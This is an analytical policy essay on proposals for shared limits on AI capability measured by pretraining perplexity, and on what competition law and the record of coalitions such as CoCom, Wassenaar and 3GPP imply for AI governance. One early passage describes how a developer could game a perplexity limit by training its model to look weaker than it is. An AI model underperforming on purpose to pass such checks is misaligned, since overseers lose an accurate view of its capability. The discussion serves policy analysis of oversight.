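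On 30 November 2026, two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argue that without shared rules a cautious company falls behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

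They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Its loss is the average, over many words, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance, its loss is about 2.1 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

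Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of falling loss and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. A company at its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into the later stage.

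A company could also cheat by making its model look much weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. If one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of these words a probability of *e*<sup>−50</sup>, the average loss would rise by about 0.5 and perplexity would be roughly 1.65 times as high. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

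The choice of measure has commercial consequences too. A limit on pretraining loss would do more harm to a company that relied on pretraining than to one whose strength was reinforcement learning. Outsiders should therefore be able to see which company argued for which measure, as they can in 3GPP, where companies' proposals are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a good start by arguing in public and publishing their scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

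But outsiders can't check the scores without access to the unfinished models, and scores from different companies are hard to compare. A government institute could solve much of this by keeping a secret collection of text and running every company's model on it. The institutes' network already works to make test results comparable, though it would need the companies' permission or a law to run the models.

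Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh for an opening proposal, but as it stands, an outsider who thought a limit too loose could only complain publicly and hope to embarrass the company.

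Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki, in a September essay, called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. If a legislature set the limits, voters could at least replace the legislators responsible.

### What competition law would allow

Competition law gives outsiders one real way to challenge a limit agreed among companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better products looks very much like such an agreement. Customers and rivals harmed by the promise could sue for three times their losses.

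Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they were setting a safety standard. Courts treat such standards more leniently if the process is fair and the restriction goes no further than it needs to.

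EU law also prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but exempts some that benefit consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike cleaner exhaust, the technology that an AI limit would hold back might endanger the public, but AI companies would still have to show that the restriction was indispensable.

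Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, is for each company to adopt the common limits individually. A company that decides alone to slow down breaks no competition law. But if several companies had agreed on the limits in private first, a court could treat their separate announcements as evidence of an agreement. Publishing the discussion would let regulators and customers object early, though it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

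Competition law protects only some of the people affected. A business that wanted a more powerful model could sue the companies for agreeing to withhold it, but someone who feared an accident could not use the same law to challenge the limit as too high.

Companies would face less legal risk if a government imposed the limit, and American law lets them lobby for one together. The government could also sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Such an agreement gives them a defence against competition claims. The act provides for an official to chair the meetings, public notice and a transcript, though officials can close sensitive sessions. No court has decided whether a law written to secure defence supplies could cover a limit on what AI can do.

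## What made the coalitions open or closed

Most of the coalitions that set rules for technology and trade eventually published the rules but kept the argument behind them private. The clearest exception is 3GPP, which publishes the argument too. The coalitions also differ in who may join and in what an outsider can do about a bad decision:

| Coalition | Legal form | Who may join | How it decides | What is public | Hearing for outsiders | Appeal, court or parliament | Scheduled review |
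|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Informal agreement | Western allies; no public criteria | Unanimity | Some national lists, no decisions | None | No appeal; questions in some parliaments | Lists every three or four years, then continuously |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Informal arrangement | Exporting states that meet public criteria, if every member agrees | Consensus on lists; each state alone on licences | Lists, not debates | No duty to hear anyone | Only under national law | Lists yearly, the arrangement every four years |
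| 3GPP | Agreement among standards bodies | Companies and other organisations, through a partner body | Consensus, or a 71 per cent vote | Specifications, proposals, meeting reports | Full part for anyone who joins | Internal appeals; courts on patents and competition | Election of chairs every two years |
| EU harmonised standards since 2023 | EU regulation | National bodies from the European Economic Area | Votes of national bodies | Drafts, for comment | Companies draft and comment | Appeals within ETSI; EU courts | Commission report every five years |
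| ACTA | Treaty, never in force | Founders, then others on the founders' terms | Every member must ratify amendments | Official draft after almost two years of talks | Selected companies | European Parliament's veto | By its committee, no fixed date |
| Chip-equipment controls of 2023 | Private understanding, then national rules | Three countries that make the machines | Each government alone | National rules, not the understanding | Japan before its rule, the United States after | National courts and parliaments, with narrow powers | None announced |
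| Pax Silica | Non-binding declarations | Governments that the United States approaches | No written rule | Declarations, in two versions | Some companies at a summit | US Congress, over American money | None announced |
| Network of AI institutes | Mission statement | The ten founders so far | No binding decisions | Guidance and test results | Companies and civil society at one meeting | None | None announced |
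| Draft treaty to halt AI development | Treaty, only proposed | Other states, but the founders choose who governs | Consensus of the United States and China | Treaty text; secret information by invitation | States that the founders invite | Dispute process for states | No end date |

Coalitions that control exports often revise their lists of controlled items. CoCom completed seven list reviews between 1954 and 1975, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, and it adopted continuous review in 1985, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*. Reviews of the coalition itself are rarer. Every four years Wassenaar's members assess how well the arrangement functions, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, but they are judging their own work. Only Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, obliged its founders to renegotiate their voting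 shares by a set date.

Coalitions might differ in openness because of their purpose, their legal form, or how much their members depend on a single member. These causes can't be cleanly separated with so few cases, because the export-control coalitions also tend to be informal and to rely on American technology. The cases that break this pattern are the most useful for telling the causes apart.

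### Recruiting suppliers and attracting users

A technical standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Ten compatible phone networks can make 45 roaming agreements with one another, and twenty can make 190. An embargo, however, becomes less useful with every seller that ignores it. If six companies make a machine and one of them sells it to the target, the other five have given up revenue for very little. Standards bodies should therefore be open, while embargo committees should be closed.

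This fits 3GPP and CoCom well. It also explains why embargo committees are less closed to some outsiders than to others. They recruit suppliers, sometimes unfriendly ones, and leave out buyers, because an embargo needs every supplier to take part. The United States therefore sought Soviet cooperation in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, CoCom spent years seeking cooperation from neutral countries, and Wassenaar asks applicants to be producers or exporters.

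The EU's harmonised standards fit the explanation worst. As a standards body, ETSI should want as many participants as it can get. Yet since 2023 EU law has reserved important votes for European national bodies, and in 2026 the Commission proposed to exclude some suppliers from the work altogether.

The EU can limit who votes on its standards because its law leads companies to adopt them anyway. A foreign camera maker will probably follow a harmonised standard even if it had no vote. 3GPP has no comparable law behind it, so it has to attract companies by letting them take part. A coalition's purpose therefore matters mainly because it affects whether the rule-makers need outsiders to cooperate voluntarily. A standards body can also close if its rule-makers can compel cooperation.

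Some strategists want to use standards much as governments use embargoes. In a chapter of *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (Gorman, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), Shotaro Nagino, an economic-security consultant, proposes an "economic security exception". Japan, the United States and Europe would jointly refuse an international standard that harmed them and use their combined market to establish another. Nagino cites as precedent the exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks, which he thinks in effect rejected the standard that contained Huawei's polar codes.

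Governments paid heavily to replace a supplier's equipment, but none of them left the standard that the supplier had helped to write. A 5G network that Ericsson or Nokia builds still uses polar codes, because phones would not work with it otherwise. Refusing a standard before anyone has built to it would be cheaper, but the countries that refused would still lose the benefit of sharing one with everybody else.

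### When courts and parliaments have a hold

ACTA needed the European Parliament's consent and failed to get it, while Pax Silica's declarations needed nobody's consent. This contrast suggests that courts and parliaments can constrain a coalition only when it needs a treaty, a statute or a public rule.

A case from the UN Security Council supports this. *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) describes how the Council put Al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network, on a list of suspected financiers of terrorism. Those listed had no chance to defend themselves and learned of the decision only afterwards. The freeze on the network's assets hurt tens of thousands of Somalis, many of whom lived on money from relatives abroad.

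No court could review the Security Council itself, but the freeze took effect in Europe through an EU regulation. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that this regulation had violated the right of the network's Swedish foundation to be heard. After litigation of this kind, the Council's committee began giving people on the list a summary of why they were listed. The court was able to change the committee's procedure because the Council needed EU law to carry out its decisions in Europe.

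3GPP complicates this explanation. It has no treaty or statute behind it, but companies have gone to court over the patents in its standards and even over the conduct of its chairs. They could do so because 3GPP's members are mostly companies, which were subject to patent and competition law before they joined. Informal agreements protect government officials from review far better than they protect firms.

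Making a rule public does not guarantee much accountability. The Dutch government published its controls on chip equipment but did not need parliament's approval for them. It is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the coalition can block a decision before it takes effect or overturn it afterwards.

### Who needs whom

CoCom's members had equal votes, but the United States had more influence. In the mid-1970s the committee refused requests from the allies but none from the United States. In the chip-equipment controls, the United States could threaten to use its control over American components, and in Pax Silica it supplies most of the money and much of the technology. Filer warns that if one country is the main funder of a small group, it could capture the group's agenda. Companies also depended on Motorola, whose patents gave it great influence over who could sell GSM phones.

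The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't change a control list or expel a member without Russia's agreement, even though they hardly depend on Russia for the technology they control and most of them have imposed sanctions on it. A vote can therefore give real power to a government that the others don't need, though only to block decisions. When the United States and its allies wanted new controls in 2022, they went outside the arrangement, where Russia had no vote and the terms depended mostly on American technology. A veto protects a weak or isolated member only as long as the others want something they can't arrange without it.

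CoCom's later years are also a poor fit. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* judges that by 1979 American aid had long since stopped giving Washington any leverage over its allies. Yet the United States was still responsible for nearly every refusal. It wanted the strictest embargo of any member, so it gained whenever the committee failed to agree.

The consequences of failing to agree can thus matter as much as who depends on whom. If 3GPP's engineers cannot agree on a code, there is no standard and every company loses sales. Both camps therefore had a reason to accept a compromise in 2016, while CoCom's strictest member had no such reason.

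### Disregard and organisation

Stewart mainly argues that cross-border rule-making bodies give too little weight to the poorly organised and too much to powerful states and businesses. He calls this disregard. A body disregards people if it does not find out how a decision will affect them, denies them information or the chance to submit evidence, or ignores their concerns when it explains itself. Disregard can also lie in the result, if the body then harms them without adequate justification.

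Stewart traces the problem to how these bodies are built. Officials with a single mission, such as protecting patents or opening markets, come to overlook everyone else's interests. Ministers and civil servants conduct the negotiations, so legislatures and courts lose some of their influence over policy. He also draws on the scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that dividing rules among many specialised bodies helps rich countries because poor ones can't join forces across subjects.

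One of his examples, the International Conference on Harmonisation, is close to the coalitions in the table. It brought together the drug regulators of the EU, the United States and Japan with the pharmaceutical industry to agree on common rules for drug trials. Trials cost less in developing countries, so companies had a reason to run them there. The conference broadly allowed the use of placebos, although doctors and some developing countries had ethical objections. In one trial in Thailand, some pregnant women with HIV received a placebo although doctors knew of drugs that reduced the risk of their babies catching the virus. Some bioethicists defend such trials where patients would otherwise get no treatment, so the rule may have been justifiable, but the women most at risk had no part in making it.

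Stewart thinks only some of the people a rule affects deserve a hearing. The WTO may ignore companies that go bankrupt because of foreign competition, since its job is to promote competition. The claim to a hearing is strongest when the harm is serious and falls on identifiable people, above all someone a body has singled out for punishment. By that measure, a company on the Entity List has a better claim than a manufacturer that has to follow a new phone standard, and Ayta families who might lose their homes to the industrial hub in Luzon have a better claim than either. Stewart leaves aside the disregard of weaker states, which he thinks raises different problems, so his argument supports giving a Brazilian exporter a hearing more directly than it supports giving Brazil a seat.

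Private rule-making has its own bias, according to the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their book *New Global Rulers*. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews about three private bodies: the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO and the IEC. ISO and the IEC produce 85 per cent of international standards for manufactured goods.

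They found that influence went to those who learned early what a body was planning and could present a common position, rather than following a country's economic power. Both depended on how well institutions at home passed on information and settled differences. American institutions did this well in finance but not in product standards, and European institutions did the opposite, so American interests tended to win in accounting and European interests in manufactured goods.

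This is a problem for the dependence explanation, at least in standards work. It also offers outsiders some hope, because a country can improve its organisation faster than its economy, though organisation costs money. Nagino cites the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, as reporting that China's government covers the roughly $300,000 it costs Chinese experts to take part in 3GPP, and few poor countries could do the same.

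The findings may not carry over fully to 3GPP, where companies vote for themselves and do not have to agree on a national position first. They apply better to the EU's 2022 reform, which moved decisions from companies to national bodies. That reform could help small businesses in countries with an attentive national body and hurt those in countries with a weak one.

### Deadlock and the right to rule

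Defenders of coalitions point to slow progress and poor compliance under near-universal agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its conferences have produced only two final documents since 1995, and the nuclear powers have largely failed to carry out the disarmament steps in them, according to *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*.

Powerful companies can also write the rules in a universal body. In 2019 the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Wouters notes that African states in particular tend to follow ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own. The people who would be under surveillance had no more say in these standards than they would have had in a coalition.

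In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when an international institution has the right to make rules. They reject the idea that every state must consent, because many governments abuse their own citizens and requiring their agreement would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also reject worldwide democracy as a condition, because there is no global public that could practise it.

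Under their proposed standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should match its stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge even its goals and the terms on which it answers to others.

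A coalition of democracies could pass this test without admitting anyone, but the requirements on conduct and information are demanding. If a government justifies an export control on national security grounds and then trades it away, as the United States did with chip-design software in 2025, outsiders may reasonably doubt that security was the reason.

How beneficial a coalition seems depends on what it is compared with. CoCom may well have been better than no coordination, and better than a universal body in which the Soviet Union had a vote. It looks worse than a version of CoCom that released its decisions after six months, as the National Academies panel proposed. Buchanan and Keohane's standard allows this more demanding comparison, because they hold that an institution weakens its claim to legitimacy if it persistently refuses a feasible and significant improvement.

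They also expect outsiders to lack the facts to make such comparisons, so they count persistent secrecy against an institution, much as a buyer becomes suspicious of a used car if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect it. CoCom would have failed this part of the test. 3GPP does well on it, although few people outside the industry have the expertise to use what it publishes.

### Votes, hearings and reasons

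The critics' best answer to the problem of deadlock is that requiring a coalition to publish a draft, read the comments and respond to them does not give hostile governments a veto. Outsiders may also know things that the members do not, as security researchers did about Wassenaar's control on intrusion software. Stevenson, in *The Wisdom of the Many in Global Governance*, argues more broadly that institutions are more likely to reach correct decisions if they include more people. The Wassenaar episode supports a narrower claim, since those researchers were specialists.

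Defenders can reply that such procedures mostly help those who are already powerful. When the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, began inviting comments on its proposals, some community groups responded, but Stewart notes that most comments came from academics and large industry groups. A coalition could spend months answering companies without hearing from the people with the most at stake.

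Defenders of these coalitions can argue that the alternative is often one powerful state acting alone. Buchanan and Keohane think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside any institution. This is a good argument for a coalition whose members can restrain the strongest member, but a much weaker one for an arrangement like that in the MATCH Act, which would leave allies little choice.

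The defenders have the better case against giving outsiders votes. Stewart himself doubts that this would work well as a general remedy, because members resist sharing power, a body may do its job less well, and it is hard to say who speaks for a scattered group. But the critics are more persuasive that coalitions should hear outsiders and give reasons for their decisions. This requires members to give up much less power than sharing votes would, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting notice-and-comment procedures for international institutions. The risk that industry will dominate the comments is a better reason to seek out and pay for other people's participation than to refuse comments altogether.

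### What carries over to AI

Common tests are the part of AI policy most like a phone standard. A test result means more if other institutes and developers measure the same thing in the same way, so the network of AI institutes would gain from admitting India or Brazil. The network could also copy 3GPP and publish each proposal under its sponsor's name, even if the test questions stay secret.

Limits on training and controls on chips are more like an embargo. The states or companies they restrict are unlikely to get a vote, but the coalition could still give them reasons. The UN's summaries for people on its sanctions list are a possible model for this when part of the evidence is secret. If inspectors refused a Brazilian university permission to train a model, they could tell the university that the run exceeded a limit, or that the data included dangerous biological research, without publishing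 the data. Security may justify hiding the details of a weapon or the weak points in a developer's defences, but it is much harder to see why it would justify hiding the limit itself or which members supported it.

An outsider can't judge whether a particular secret is necessary, so somebody independent of the coalition, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, needs access to it. Publishing secrets after a delay could also help. Six months was a reasonable delay for CoCom's decisions about machine tools, but in AI a decision might no longer matter by then. Commercial secrets about AI also lose their value quickly, so a shorter delay would often be enough. But instructions for making a pathogen would remain dangerous however long a coalition waited.

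Rapid change also makes it hard to consult people before a rule takes effect, even for the one month Japan allowed for comments on its chip-equipment controls. An AI coalition might instead put an urgent rule into force immediately, invite comments the same day, and let the rule lapse on a fixed date unless members renewed it and answered the comments. The draft treaty to halt AI development would similarly let emergency changes to its training limits expire, but it gives outsiders no chance to comment.

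Automatic expiry suits a rule whose main cost is lost trade. It would be dangerous for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a single member could end the limit by blocking its renewal. It would be safer to keep such a limit in force while members disagree, as CoCom did with its embargo, and to require members to publish fresh reasons at each review. The duty to give reasons would then matter more, because the member that wanted the strictest limit would have the advantage that the United States had in CoCom.

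A parliamentary veto stopped ACTA, but that check would apply to only some agreements to halt AI development. In many countries, a treaty would need the legislature's approval, while a promise among companies or a non-binding declaration by governments would not. Customers and rivals can challenge the companies under competition law, but there is no obvious equivalent for a declaration by governments.

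Market pressure is the factor that applies least well to AI. India could threaten to split the market for mobile phones, and a buyer that one Wassenaar member refuses can try another member. AI chips depend on so few suppliers that a country they refuse may be unable to get chips elsewhere, so a hearing before the refusal and an appeal after it matter more in AI.

Because there are so few suppliers, however, each country that hosts one has unusual influence over a coalition's terms. The Netherlands or Japan could ask, as a condition of agreeing to the next round of chip controls, that foreign buyers get notice, a chance to comment and written reasons. They can do so only while the United States needs their agreement, and the MATCH Act would largely remove that need.
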